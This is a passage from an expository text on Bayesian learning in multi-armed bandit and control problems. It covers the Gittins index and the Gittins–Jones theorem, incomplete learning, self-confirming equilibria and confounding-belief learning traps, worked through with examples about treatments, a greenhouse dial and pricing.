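Here rₜ is the arm's reward in period t, and τ is the period in which the agent leaves the arm. The agent chooses a stopping rule, which can depend on the results so far but must allow at least one trial. The numerator is the discounted reward the agent expects before leaving. The denominator is the discounted time it expects to spend on the arm, where a period t steps ahead counts as δᵗ of a period. The index is the highest expected discounted reward per unit of expected discounted time that any stopping rule can achieve.

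To see that the two definitions agree, compare taking the safe arm forever with using the uncertain arm until τ and then taking the safe arm forever. The second plan gains the uncertain arm's rewards up to τ and gives up λ in each of those periods, so its advantage is

E[ Σ δᵗ rₜ ] − λ E[ Σ δᵗ ].

This is positive exactly when the ratio for that stopping rule exceeds λ. So the uncertain arm is worth trying if the best ratio exceeds λ, and the agent is indifferent if the two are equal.

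The prospector's best rule at a belief of 1/17 is to pan for one day, leave if he finds nothing, and stay forever if he finds a nugget. His expected discounted reward is 0.162 and his expected discounted time is 1.265. Dividing the reward by the time gives 0.128 again.

### The Gittins–Jones theorem

Gittins and Jones proved that an agent maximises its expected discounted reward by always choosing the arm with the highest current index. Scully and Terenin also give the converse, that a policy is not optimal if it ever chooses an arm with a lower index. With the index, the doctor can solve five problems with 100 states each instead of one problem with ten billion combinations.

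The theorem assumes that the agent uses one arm at a time and that the other arms do not change in the meantime. It also assumes that the arms are independent, so results from one give no information about another, and that the reward in each period depends only on the arm in use. Discounting must be geometric, so each period counts δ times as much as the one before.

A puzzle that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979 shows how the index can improve on a calculation that looks only one step ahead. In Scully and Terenin's version, an agent can open boxes at a cost of 1 each and keep the contents of one. It has already opened a box containing 10. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, while box B contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose A, which would leave it with 11 on average, against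 10.6 for B. But it can open both, and starting with B would leave it with 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for starting with A. The indices give this order directly. A box's index is the sure prize that would make the agent indifferent to opening it, which is 12 for A and 13 for B.

In one proof of the theorem, the agent pays an imaginary owner a fee each time it uses an arm. The fee starts at the arm's index. The agent then breaks even on average if it leaves at the best time, and can't do better by leaving at any other time, because the index is the highest average reward the arm can provide. If bad results push the index below the fee, the owner lowers the fee to match, which is just enough to keep the agent playing. The owner never raises the fee, even if the index recovers.

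At these fees, no policy has a positive expected profit on any arm, so a policy's expected total reward cannot exceed its expected total fees. The two are equal if the agent never stops playing an arm whose index is above its fee, because the gains from those periods offset the losses from others.

An arm's fees never rise, and they depend only on that arm's results. Because later payments count for less, paying the highest fees first gives the largest possible discounted total. An agent that follows the index pays the fees in this order, so it pays as much as any policy could. It also never leaves an arm during a good spell, so it earns as much as it pays. No policy can therefore earn more. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2019) uses the reverse of this argument, in which playing is costly and the agent receives the smallest compensation that keeps it willing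 to continue.

The proof relies on geometric discounting because a delay then multiplies all of an arm's future rewards by the same factor, which leaves its fair fee unchanged. With a fixed last period, a delay leaves fewer periods in which to play the arm, so its fair fee can fall. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives an example with two equally weighted periods. The first arm has an expected reward of 0, and the agent is more uncertain about it than about the second. An index adapted to two periods favours the second arm when its expected reward exceeds about 0.082, but the Bayes-optimal policy chooses it only above about 0.116.

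The theorem's other conditions are less important. It originally applied to arms whose future depends only on their current state, but El Karoui and Karatzas (1993) proved it in *General Gittins index processes in discrete time* for arms whose future can depend on their entire history.

### Computing an index

Suppose the doctor considers every cure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for a new treatment (a uniform prior), and her δ is 0.9. After s cures and f failures, her expected cure rate is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2) by Bayes' rule.

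Any stopping rule gives a lower bound on the index. If she tries the treatment once and leaves, the ratio is 0.5. A better rule is to continue until the first failure. Under her prior, the chance that the first t patients all recover is 1/(t + 1), so she expects a discounted reward of

1/2 + 0.9/3 + 0.9²/4 + … ≈ 1.732

over a discounted time of

1 + 0.9/2 + 0.9²/3 + … ≈ 2.558.

The ratio is about 0.677, and the best rule does slightly better.

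Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, find the exact value with a method that Katehakis had developed with Arthur Veinott. They imagine that before each patient the doctor can erase the treatment's record and go back to her original belief. Let V(s, f) be the most she can then expect in total after s cures and f failures, and let p be her expected cure rate. For any record other than the empty one,

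V(s, f) = max { V(0, 0), p + δ[ p V(s + 1, f) + (1 − p) V(s, f + 1) ] }.

The first option is to start over and the second is to continue. Starting over is worth V(0, 0), the same as a safe arm that pays (1 − δ)V(0, 0) per period. With an empty record, starting over and continuing are the same, so she is indifferent between them. The index of the untried treatment is therefore (1 − δ)V(0, 0).

Because a record can grow without limit, Katehakis and Derman cut the calculation off after a large number of patients. They solve it once assuming, pessimistically, that the treatment then keeps its current expected cure rate forever, and once assuming, optimistically, that it then cures everyone. The true value lies between the two results, and a later cutoff brings them closer together.

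Their table for δ = 0.9 gives total discounted values of 7.028 for an untried treatment and 5.001 after one failure. Multiplying by 1 − δ, or 0.1, converts these totals to indices of 0.703 and 0.500.

| Record of the new treatment | Expected cure rate | Gittins index (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 1 failure | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1 cure | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 1 cure, 1 failure | 0.500 | 0.635 |
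| 1 cure, 2 failures | 0.400 | 0.516 |
| 9 cures, 9 failures | 0.500 | 0.537 |
| 49 cures, 49 failures | 0.500 | 0.508 |

Four of these records have an expected cure rate of one half, but the index falls from 0.703 to 0.508 as the evidence grows. In *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, Gittins and Wang (1992) call the difference between the index and the expected immediate reward the learning component. It is 0.203 for the untried treatment and only 0.008 after 98 patients, when one more result would hardly change the doctor's estimate of the cure rate.

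The index also depends on δ. For an untried treatment, Katehakis and Derman's other tables give about 0.559 when δ is 0.5 and 0.621 when δ is 0.75.

### Giving up on the better treatment

Suppose the standard treatment cures 60% of patients and the new one, unknown to the doctor, cures 70%. The new treatment's index of 0.703 is above 0.6, so she tries it. If the first patient is not cured, which happens with probability 0.3, the index falls to 0.500, and she goes back to the standard treatment and never uses the new one again.

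We can confirm this without the table by supposing, as in the earlier examples, that a second trial would reveal the cure rate exactly. Under her new belief, the cure rate exceeds 0.6 by about 0.021 on average (counting every lower rate as an excess of zero). The trial would therefore be worth 0.333 + 9 × 0.621, or about 5.93, which is less than the standard treatment's value of 6.

The doctor may still abandon the new treatment after it cures the first patient. If it fails on the next two, the index drops to 0.516 and she leaves, which adds 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 6.3 percentage points, to the probability that she abandons it. She also leaves when the record reaches two cures and three failures, three of each, or four of each. The probability of reaching one of these five records is about 45%, and longer records add a little more. So a doctor who follows the optimal policy, with no initial bias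 against the new treatment, abandons it about half the time even though it is the better one.

### Why the arm in use can stay in use

The doctor learns nothing from the standard treatment, so she never gets a new reason to stop using it. An agent can also stay with an uncertain arm forever, although each new result could in principle make the agent switch.

An arm's index depends only on δ and the agent's belief about that arm. When arms are independent, only an arm's own results change that belief, so while the agent keeps using one arm, the indices of the others stay fixed. If M is the highest of these, the agent switches only if the index of the arm it is using falls below M.

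The doctor may never have a run of bad luck long enough to make her abandon the new treatment. After her first patient on it recovers, her expected cure rate for it is two thirds, and M is 0.6. An arm's index is never lower than its expected reward, so if she ever abandons the treatment, her expected cure rate at that moment will be below 0.6.

She must assign a probability of at least 1/6 to staying forever. Because she updates by Bayes' rule, the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her present estimate of two thirds. In every future where she leaves, her estimate falls below 0.6, so the futures where she stays must bring the average up to two thirds. Since no estimate can be higher than 1, those futures need a total probability of at least 1/6.

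The same argument applies to any arm that an index policy selects, even one whose expected reward starts below M. Such an arm has an index of at least M, and the index is a weighted average of the arm's expected rewards under the best stopping rule. Under that rule, the agent stays with the arm only while the index is at least its starting value. The expected reward therefore has some chance of reaching M before the agent has any reason to leave, and from then on the argument about averages applies.

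This argument does not depend on the true quality of the unused arms. Suppose the doctor has two untried treatments with uniform priors and no standard treatment. One cures 80% of patients and the other 60%. Both indices start at 0.703, and she happens to begin with the better treatment. With probability 0.2, it fails on its first patient, and she switches to the worse one. The better treatment's index falls to 0.500 and stays there while the treatment is unused.

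As long as the worse treatment's failures do not outnumber its cures, her expected cure rate for it is at least one half and she has no reason to return to the better one. For a treatment that cures 60% of patients, the chance that failures never outnumber cures is 1 − 0.4/0.6, or one third. So she has about a one in fifteen chance of staying with the worse treatment in this way alone. If she does, she will learn its cure rate almost exactly but still have only one patient's result for the better treatment.

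### The general results

Banks and Sundaram proved their theorem for arms that each belong to one of a finite number of types. A type is a possible distribution of rewards, such as "cures 90%" or "cures 10%". They showed that if an optimal strategy selects an arm, there is at least one type under which that arm has a positive probability of remaining optimal forever.

The theorem alone does not imply that the agent settles on an inferior arm. If the worst type of one arm were better than the best type of every other, settling on that arm would be correct. But when the possible rewards overlap, an unused arm may be better than the one in use. Because the arms are independent, the agent learns nothing about the unused arm from the one in use, so it won't switch back just because the unused arm is better.

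Banks and Sundaram show that better types are more likely to survive if the types satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that a higher reward is always stronger evidence for a better type. The property holds when the rewards are cures and failures. It can fail for other rewards, and then better types are not always more likely to survive.

In this constructed example, a safe arm pays 3 and δ is 0.9. A new arm has three equally likely types. The bad type always pays 0, the mediocre type always pays 4, and the good type pays 100 one time in twenty and otherwise 0, for an average of 5. The agent tries the new arm. If it is mediocre, the first reward reveals this and the agent keeps it forever. If it is good, the agent keeps it only if the first reward is 100, which happens one time in twenty. Otherwise the first reward is 0, and the agent thinks the arm slightly more likely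 to be bad than good. The arm's index falls to about 2.9, below the safe arm's 3, so the agent switches to the safe arm.

For an infinite sequence of arms, Banks and Sundaram give the conditions under which the index still identifies every optimal strategy. Suppose the doctor has an endless supply of untried treatments, each with a uniform prior. She can always switch to an untried treatment with an index of 0.703, so she drops a treatment when its index falls below that. Eventually she finds one whose index never does, and she stays with it. It might cure 75% of patients, although the supply contains infinitely many treatments that cure more than 95%.

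An agent that cares only about its long-run success rate can do better. *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997) describes a strategy of Herschkorn, Peköz and Ross in which the agent leaves the first arm after one failure, the second after two in a row, the third after three in a row, and so on. With uniform priors, its success rate approaches 100%. But the agent spends so many trials on mediocre arms that its success rate over the first 500 is only 79%, while the paper's own strategies reach up to 92%.

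Banks and Sundaram's theorem does not cover the doctor's uniform prior, which allows infinitely many possible cure rates. Brezzi and Lai (2000) removed this restriction in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, with a simple proof of incomplete learning that generalises both Rothschild's result and Banks and Sundaram's. The "endogenous data" of the title are results that exist only because the agent chose to produce them. Banks and Sundaram describe in more detail which types survive, but Brezzi and Lai show that incomplete learning does not depend on a short list of types. It follows from discounting and from the fact that beliefs about an unused arm do not change.

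### Correlated arms and costly switching

Berry and colleagues caution that independence is often doubtful in practice. For example, the molecules a company tests as drugs may resemble one another, so a result for one is evidence about the rest.

When arms are correlated, using one arm can change the agent's beliefs about the others. This can help the agent, as it did when the doctor knew the two cure rates but not which treatment had which.

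The Gittins–Jones theorem also fails when arms are correlated, because an arm may be valuable for what it reveals about the others. Suppose one of ten doors pays 1 every period and the other nine pay nothing. An eleventh option also pays nothing but reveals which door pays. With δ = 0.9, using this option first gives an expected discounted payoff of 9, compared with about 6.5 for trying the doors one by one. But the eleventh option considered alone has an index of 0, while each untried door has an index of about 0.53, so an agent that followed these indices would never use the eleventh option.

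Wang (2023), in *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations*, shows that the theorem still holds when the rewards of different arms are related, provided that the agent's information satisfies a conditional independence property. Roughly, given what it has already seen, the agent must learn nothing more about the other arms from further results on one arm. The eleventh option violates this condition.

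Scully and Terenin call the theorem fragile, but they report that policies based on the index still perform well in several problems where it is not optimal, including some with correlated rewards.

Switching costs cause another problem. If the doctor has to retrain her staff whenever she changes treatments, a treatment is worth more to her if she is already using it than if she has to switch to it. A score that depends only on her belief about the treatment cannot reflect this. *On Learning and Information Acquisition with Respect to Future* reports that Banks and Sundaram proved in 1994 that no index policy is optimal for every bandit problem with switching costs. They also said that it is hard to imagine an economic problem in which switching is free.

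A penalty for switching can stop an agent from experimenting at all. In the example where the standard treatment cures 60% of patients, if the first trial of the new treatment revealed its exact cure rate, the doctor would lose an average of 0.1 of a cure on that patient and gain an average of 0.08 on every later one, for a total discounted gain of 0.62. A real trial reveals less, so the actual gain is smaller. If the penalty for changing treatments is more than 0.62 of a cure, she never tries the new one and never learns its cure rate, even if it would cure every patient.

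## What a Bayesian learner is guaranteed in the long run

Many decisions don't divide into separate arms. Suppose a gardener controls the temperature of a greenhouse with an unlabeled dial. Each morning he chooses a setting x, and the day's temperature is α + βx plus a random error due to the weather. He doesn't know α or β, and he wants the temperature to be as close as possible to 20°C. He can't use the Gittins index to choose a setting, because any setting he tries can tell him something about all the others.

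In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) study the general problem behind this example. An agent has a prior over unknown parameters. In each period it chooses an action and observes an outcome, whose distribution depends on the action and the parameters. It then collects a reward, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses again, discounting later rewards by δ. Bellman's equation applies as before, with the agent's belief as the state. Bandit problems, including those with correlated arms, are special cases.

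Easley and Kiefer prove that, under general conditions, the agent's beliefs converge to a limit. In some problems but not in others, the optimal policy leads to complete learning, meaning that the limit is certainty about the true parameters.

### Beliefs settle under any policy

A Bayesian agent's possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to its present belief. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. For the doctor whose prior is 0.4, the average is 0.42 × 0.857 + 0.58 × 0.069 = 0.4.

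Because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, the squared changes in a martingale of probabilities have a limited expected total. Changes in different periods are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the belief the doctor finally reaches. That variance is at most 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which it reaches if she ends up certain, at 1 with probability 0.4 and at 0 with probability 0.6. She can therefore expect at most 24 changes of 0.1 or more, however many patients she treats. The first trial of the new treatment alone accounts for 0.15 of the 0.24 on average. The expected total of the squared changes still to come shrinks towards zero, and her belief settles.

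If learning is complete, the doctor's belief moves by the full 0.24. If she stops after one failure, when her probability is 0.069, she forgoes the remaining movement of 0.069 × 0.931, or about 0.064 on the same measure.

This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the beliefs of a myopic agent, or of one that acts at random, also converge. But it depends on the prior, because the expectations in the argument are the agent's own. *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control* (Battigalli and Lanzani, 2016) deals with this by assuming a finite list of hypotheses, with positive prior probability on the true one. The agent's probability for any event is then a weighted average over the hypotheses, with positive weight on the true one. So if the agent assigns probability one to its beliefs converging, they also converge with probability one under the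 true hypothesis.

A continuous prior, such as the uniform prior over cure rates, gives each exact value probability zero. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, point out that the martingale argument then covers all parameter values except possibly a set with prior probability zero, which may contain the true value. They add that the argument fails when the prior is misspecified, meaning that it gives probability zero to the truth.

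In their example, an agent observes a fair coin but is sure that it lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. Because the coin is fair, the lead of heads over tails wanders back and forth without limit. The agent therefore becomes almost certain of 75%, later almost certain of 25%, and keeps switching forever.

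*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) studies agents with misspecified priors whose actions determine what they observe. If such an agent settles on an action, it must be the best action under some belief that fits that action's results as closely as the agent's hypotheses allow.

### When further learning is not worth its price

We can infer little from convergence alone about what the agent ends up doing. Aghion, Bolton, Harris and Jullien (1991) derive what convergence implies for an agent that follows an optimal policy.

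They compare V(μ), the value in Bellman's equation, with m(μ), the total the agent can expect if it picks the action that looks best under μ and repeats it forever, learning nothing more:

m(μ) = maxₐ r(μ, a) / (1 − δ).

V(μ) is never below m(μ), because the agent can always ignore what it learns. The difference V(μ) − m(μ) is the value of further learning minus the rewards the agent gives up to learn. Aghion and colleagues, who write Q for the belief and v(Q) − m(Q) for this difference, prove that it goes to zero with probability one.

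The proof is short in outline. In period t, an optimal agent chooses an action aₜ for which

V(μₜ) = r(μₜ, aₜ) + δ E[V(μₜ₊₁)].

Beliefs converge, and a small change in belief changes V only slightly, so eventually the agent expects tomorrow's problem to be worth about the same as today's. Replacing E[V(μₜ₊₁)] by V(μₜ) and solving gives V(μₜ) ≈ r(μₜ, aₜ) / (1 − δ). Since r(μₜ, aₜ) can't be higher than the best expected reward available today, V(μₜ) can't be much higher than m(μₜ). It can't be lower either, so the difference between V(μₜ) and m(μₜ) converges to zero.

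The expected reward from the agent's action therefore also approaches the highest available under its belief. An action is limiting if the agent chooses it, or something arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often. Every limiting action is myopically optimal under the limiting belief. However patient the agent is, it may begin by sacrificing rewards for information, but it ends up choosing as a greedy agent with the same beliefs would.

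With δ = 0.9, the doctor's value of further learning changes as follows:

| Results of the new treatment | Probability that it is good | V | m | V − m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.400 | 6.15 | 5.00 | 1.15 |
| 1 cure | 0.857 | 8.27 | 7.86 | 0.41 |
| 2 cures | 0.982 | 8.90 | 8.85 | 0.05 |
| 3 cures | 0.998 | 8.99 | 8.98 | 0.005 |
| 1 failure | 0.069 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

After three cures, further learning is worth very little because the doctor already knows almost everything. After one failure it is worth nothing, even though she still has something to learn. If someone simply told her whether the treatment was good, she would gain 0.4 of a cure per patient in the 6.9% of cases where it was. Averaged over all cases, her discounted gain would be about 0.28 of a cure.

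No one makes that offer, so she can learn only by treating a patient. After one failure, the expected loss from even a perfectly revealing trial exceeds the value of what she would learn. V − m is zero because no further learning is worth that loss, which is a much weaker condition than having nothing left to learn.

### What the agent knows about the action it settles on

Aghion and colleagues also show that the agent learns the true distribution of outcomes for each of its limiting actions. If the agent chose one action forever while still giving weight to two hypotheses that predicted different results for that action, the results would keep shifting its belief towards one of them, contradicting the assumption that the belief has settled.

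In their finite version of the problem, Battigalli and Lanzani prove that an action leaves the agent's belief unchanged, whatever the outcome, exactly when every hypothesis the agent still considers possible predicts the same distribution of outcomes for that action. If the prior gave the truth positive probability, the truth is still among those hypotheses, so their shared prediction is correct. The hypotheses can still differ in their predictions for every other action, so the agent may be badly wrong about what an alternative would yield.

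Game theorists call such a resting point a self-confirming equilibrium. The agent takes the best action given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about the results of that action. Esponda and Pouzo trace the idea to the economist Frank Hahn, who held in 1973 that equilibrium is reached only when new data no longer lead anyone to revise their theory. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed the concept for games twenty years later.

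Battigalli and Lanzani show that an optimal agent's beliefs and actions converge to a self-confirming equilibrium with probability one if its optimal strategy is unique and the limiting belief has a single best action. Without the second condition, an agent indifferent between two actions might keep alternating between them. In games against strategic opponents, play may never converge, but if it does, it still converges to a self-confirming equilibrium.

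Agents may also dislike gambles whose odds they don't know, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. In *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019) identify conditions under which this attitude does not affect which actions an agent could settle on. But they argue that it tends to discourage experiments, so the agent is more likely to get stuck on an inferior action whose results it knows.

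### The gardener's dial

The temperature the gardener gets is a linear function of his setting, but he doesn't know which one. Kiefer and Nyarko (1989), in *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning*, prove that beliefs and actions both converge in problems of this kind. Their agent takes the value of information into account. Its prior need not belong to a conjugate family (one that keeps the same mathematical form after Bayesian updating), although such a prior would make the calculations easier.

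The result about limiting actions suggests why his settings should converge. If they didn't, he would keep returning close to at least two different settings, and so would learn the average temperature at both. Two points determine a straight line, so he would know α and β. Provided that the dial has some effect, he would then use the best setting from then on, and his settings would converge after all.

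He may also find the best setting without ever learning α and β. Suppose he has settled on setting 7 and knows that the temperature there averages 18°C. If he moves the dial by d, he expects an average of 18 + βd, and the expected squared distance from 20°C changes by

−4 E[β] d + E[β²] d².

For a small enough d, the first term is larger than the second. So if he thinks β is positive on average, turning the dial up slightly will improve his expected result, even if he learns nothing from it. Setting 7 is therefore not myopically optimal, and he can't have settled on it. The same reasoning applies at any other average temperature except 20°C.

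If setting 7 gives an average of exactly 20°C, he has no reason to try another setting. The formula might be 13 + x or 6 + 2x, and he will never find out which. His learning is incomplete but adequate, like that of the doctor who never discovers whether an inferior treatment cures 10% or 30% of patients.

The argument fails if he thinks the dial is equally likely to raise or lower the temperature, because E[β] may then be zero. He can't tell which way to turn it and may stay at 18°C.

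### Constructing a case of incomplete learning

Easley and Kiefer end their 1988 paper with a procedure for generating examples in which incomplete learning is optimal. The general results require each example to have an action for which several hypotheses predict the same outcomes, and a belief over those hypotheses under which that action has the highest expected immediate reward. It must also be optimal to keep choosing the action. This holds if the discount factor δ is low enough that the information from other actions is worth no more than the immediate reward given up to get it.

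The gardener's problem can meet all three requirements. Suppose the dial has only whole-number settings and he can't tell whether the unit heats or cools. The average temperature is 13 + x if it heats and 23 − x if it cools. He considers the two equally likely, and his δ is 0.1. His daily loss is the squared distance from 20°C.

At setting 5 the average is 18°C under both hypotheses, so he learns nothing there. His expected loss is 2² = 4 a day, ignoring the weather, which adds the same amount at every setting. Moving the dial one step in either direction would bring the average to 19°C or 17°C with equal probability. That would raise today's expected loss by 1, to (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, and a larger move would raise it more.

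If he knew whether he had a heater or a cooler, he would choose setting 7 for a heater or 3 for a cooler and save 4 a day. But the saving would only start tomorrow, so at δ = 0.1 it is worth 4 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.44. Even a trial that settled the question would cost more than that. He leaves the dial at 5, and the greenhouse stays two degrees too cold forever, although one of those settings would correct it.

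The same comparison keeps him at setting 5 if his prior probability that the unit heats is between about 0.43 and 0.57. But with δ = 0.9, knowing which unit he had would be worth 36, and he would have good reason to turn the dial unless the weather was so erratic that he could learn very little from trials.

### Agents that are only nearly optimal

So far the agent has followed an exactly optimal policy. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, consider ε-optimal policies, whose expected total reward is within ε of the maximum attainable.

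One reason to do so is that an optimal policy may not exist. Foerster's thesis *Bayesian Analysis, Endogenous Data, and Convergence of Beliefs* (2006), which builds on their work, gives a simple example. An agent picks a number from 0 to 1 and receives that number as its reward, except that the reward for 1 is 0. Whatever number below 1 the agent picks, a slightly higher one would give a larger reward.

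Easley and Kiefer find that, for any ε > 0, there is an ε-optimal policy under which the agent learns every parameter that observation can identify. They also find that other ε-optimal policies lead to very different limiting beliefs.

Foerster sets out a proof of the first result in which the agent follows a nearly optimal policy for T periods and then switches to one that would reveal the parameters. Rewards are bounded and later ones are heavily discounted, so if T is large enough, what the agent does after the switch has little effect on its total reward.

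For example, suppose the doctor with δ = 0.9 treats 57 patients optimally and then gives everyone the new treatment. She then loses at most 0.4 of a cure per patient. Discounted back to the start, her total loss is at most 4 × 0.9⁵⁷, or just under 0.01 of a cure, out of an expected total of 6.15. She will learn for certain whether the treatment is good. A second doctor does the same for 57 patients but then gives everyone the standard treatment, whatever the results so far. By the same calculation, her loss is also below 0.01, but she learns nothing more.

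A policy that depends on the date can sometimes be both informative and nearly optimal when no policy based only on beliefs can. In another of Foerster's examples, one action reveals the parameter but gives no reward, while all others give a reward of 1 and reveal nothing. If the agent's choice depends only on its belief, it must take the revealing action in the first period or never, because its belief stays the same until it does. Taking it in the first period loses a reward of 1, so for small ε no such policy is both nearly optimal and informative. An agent that can also use the date can take the revealing action in the distant future, when the discounted loss is negligible.

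These policies may seem artificial because the first doctor's plan is nearly optimal only when judged from the start. When she reaches her 58th patient, the loss is no longer far off, and if she reconsiders she may well abandon the plan.

But small mistakes can have the same effect without any plan. Suppose a third doctor behaves optimally, except that whenever she means to give the standard treatment, she has a one in a thousand chance of giving the new one instead. Each mistake loses at most 0.4 of a cure on average, so at any date her expected future loss is at most 0.001 × 4 = 0.004. Yet with an endless line of patients, she will try the new treatment infinitely often and learn the truth. If the treatment is good and she gave up on it after the first patient, her next accidental trial has a 90% chance of producing a cure. A cure would return her probability that the treatment is good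 to 0.4, and she would start using it on purpose again.

She may have to treat about a thousand patients before that first mistake. Discounted to the first patient, the benefit is multiplied by about 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes it practically zero. This is why near-optimality restricts long-run beliefs so little. It restricts early choices much more. After one failure, deliberately trying the new treatment on the second patient lowers her expected total by about 0.18 of a cure. If she waits until the 58th patient, the same trial lowers the total by less than 0.001 of a cure, again discounted to the first patient.

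The prediction that a Bayesian agent gives up on a good option is therefore fairly robust over the periods the agent cares about, but the prediction that it never comes back is fragile. An occasional accident can bring the agent back almost without lowering its payoff. An observer would have to know a nearly optimal agent's small errors and habits, as well as its prior and δ, to predict what it will believe in the very long run.

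## Best actions that reveal nothing

The gardener who left his dial at 5 had only whole-number settings, so even his smallest experiment would have raised his expected loss substantially. Suppose he can turn the dial by any amount d. Since he thinks a heater and a cooler equally likely, moving away from 5 raises his expected daily loss by only d², which is almost nothing for a hundredth of a step. But he would also learn almost nothing from a step that small, because the average temperatures under his two hypotheses would differ by only a fiftieth of a degree, a difference obscured by ordinary variation in the weather.

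Setting 5 is an uninformative action because its outcomes have the same distribution under every hypothesis the agent considers. A confounding belief is one at which the agent's policy is to take an uninformative action, so the belief never changes again. If the gardener is myopic and can turn his dial freely, his only confounding belief is exactly one half.

Few agents start at exactly a confounding belief, so it matters more whether an agent that starts nearby can end up there. A confounding belief is a learning trap if beliefs converge to it with positive probability from nearby starting points. Such a trap causes the incomplete learning that McLennan (1984) found in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* for a seller with a continuous range of prices.

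### Two demand curves that cross

Harrison and colleagues give an example with two possible demand curves. A seller with no production costs can charge each customer any price p from $0.50 to $1.50. A customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p if demand is steep and 0.8 − 0.3p if it is flat. The best price is about $0.78 on the steep curve and $1.33 on the flat one.

The two curves cross at $1, where half of all customers buy in either case. A seller who charges $1 therefore learns nothing from a sale or a refusal.

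Let q be her probability that demand is flat. Averaging the two curves, she expects a customer to buy with probability

(1.4 − 0.6q) − (0.9 − 0.6q)p.

Multiplying this by p gives her expected revenue, which is highest at the price

p = (1.4 − 0.6q) / (1.8 − 1.2q).

A myopic seller charges this price. It rises with q, from $0.78 when she is sure that demand is steep to $1.33 when she is sure that it is flat, and it equals $1 when q is 2/3. At that belief her expected revenue is p − 0.5p², so $1 is the best price to charge today, even though it isn't the best price on either demand curve.

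### Why beliefs cannot jump over two thirds

A myopic seller with a belief q below 2/3 charges less than $1. At such prices, customers are more likely to buy if demand is steep, so a sale lowers q and a refusal raises it. If q is above 2/3, she charges more than $1, and the effects reverse.

| Belief that demand is flat | Price | Chance of a sale if steep | Chance of a sale if flat | Belief after a sale | Belief after a refusal |
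|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | $0.847 | 0.638 | 0.546 | 0.268 | 0.349 |
| 0.500 | $0.917 | 0.575 | 0.525 | 0.477 | 0.528 |
| 0.600 | $0.963 | 0.533 | 0.511 | 0.590 | 0.611 |
| 0.650 | $0.990 | 0.509 | 0.503 | 0.647 | 0.653 |
| 0.667 | $1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.800 | $1.095 | 0.414 | 0.471 | 0.820 | 0.783 |

On either side, only a refusal moves her towards 2/3. To see whether it can carry her past, we need her odds after a refusal. A customer refuses with probability 0.2 + 0.3p if demand is flat and 0.9p − 0.4 if it is steep. Putting her myopic price into both expressions and applying Bayes' rule gives new odds in favour of flat demand of

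q(13 − 7q) / [(1 − q)(9 − q)].

This increases with q and equals 2, the odds for a probability of 2/3, exactly when q is 2/3. So if she starts on one side of 2/3, a refusal leaves her on that side. The nearer she gets to 2/3, the closer her price is to $1 and the less she can learn from the next customer. Harrison and colleagues prove the same for any two linear demand curves that have a confounding belief.

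The doctor in the first example reached her final belief after finitely many patients and then stopped experimenting. This seller never quite reaches 2/3. She keeps adjusting her price and learning from every customer, but the adjustments and the information she gains shrink so fast that she may never find out which curve she faces.

### How often she ends in the trap

Suppose she starts with an even prior. Her belief converges, as it does under any policy, and it can settle only where new observations no longer change it. Since it can't pass 2/3, it settles either at 0, where she is certain that demand is steep, or at 2/3.

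If demand is flat, she has no chance of becoming certain that it is steep, because she updates by Bayes' rule and gave the truth a positive prior probability. So she ends in the trap with probability one.

To find what happens if demand is steep, we can use the fact that her possible final beliefs must average to her prior. If T is the overall probability of the trap,

1/2 = (2/3) × T + 0 × (1 − T),

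so T is 3/4. Flat demand, which has a prior probability of 1/2 and always leads to the trap, contributes 1/2 to this total. Steep demand must contribute the other 1/4, so it leads to the trap half the time.

Two thirds of the sellers who end in the trap therefore face flat demand. Their final belief is well calibrated, and a seller who reviewed her records would find no sign of a mistake.

If the seller's prior q₀ is below 2/3 and demand is steep, the same calculation gives a probability of q₀ / [2(1 − q₀)] that she ends in the trap. This is 1/8 for a prior of 0.2 and 3/4 for a prior of 0.6. If demand is flat, she always ends in the trap from any prior below 2/3. From a prior above 2/3, she always ends in the trap if demand is steep, but only sometimes if it is flat. For a prior of 0.9, the probability when demand is flat is about 22%.

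At $1 she earns an average of 50 cents per customer. The best price would earn about 53.3 cents if demand is flat and 54.4 cents if it is steep, so she loses about 6% of her attainable revenue in the first case and 8% in the second.

These losses continue for as long as she has customers. Harrison and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of sales from an even prior, with each curve true in half of them. They measured the loss in units of what a seller who knew the right curve would earn per customer. It averaged about 14.5 after 250 customers and 27.4 after 500. The increase of 12.9 over the last 250 customers is about 5.2% of that seller's revenue. This matches the loss expected from the trap probabilities, which is 6.25% for flat demand and 4.1% (half of 8.2%) for steep demand, or about 5.2% on average.

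### Two simple remedies

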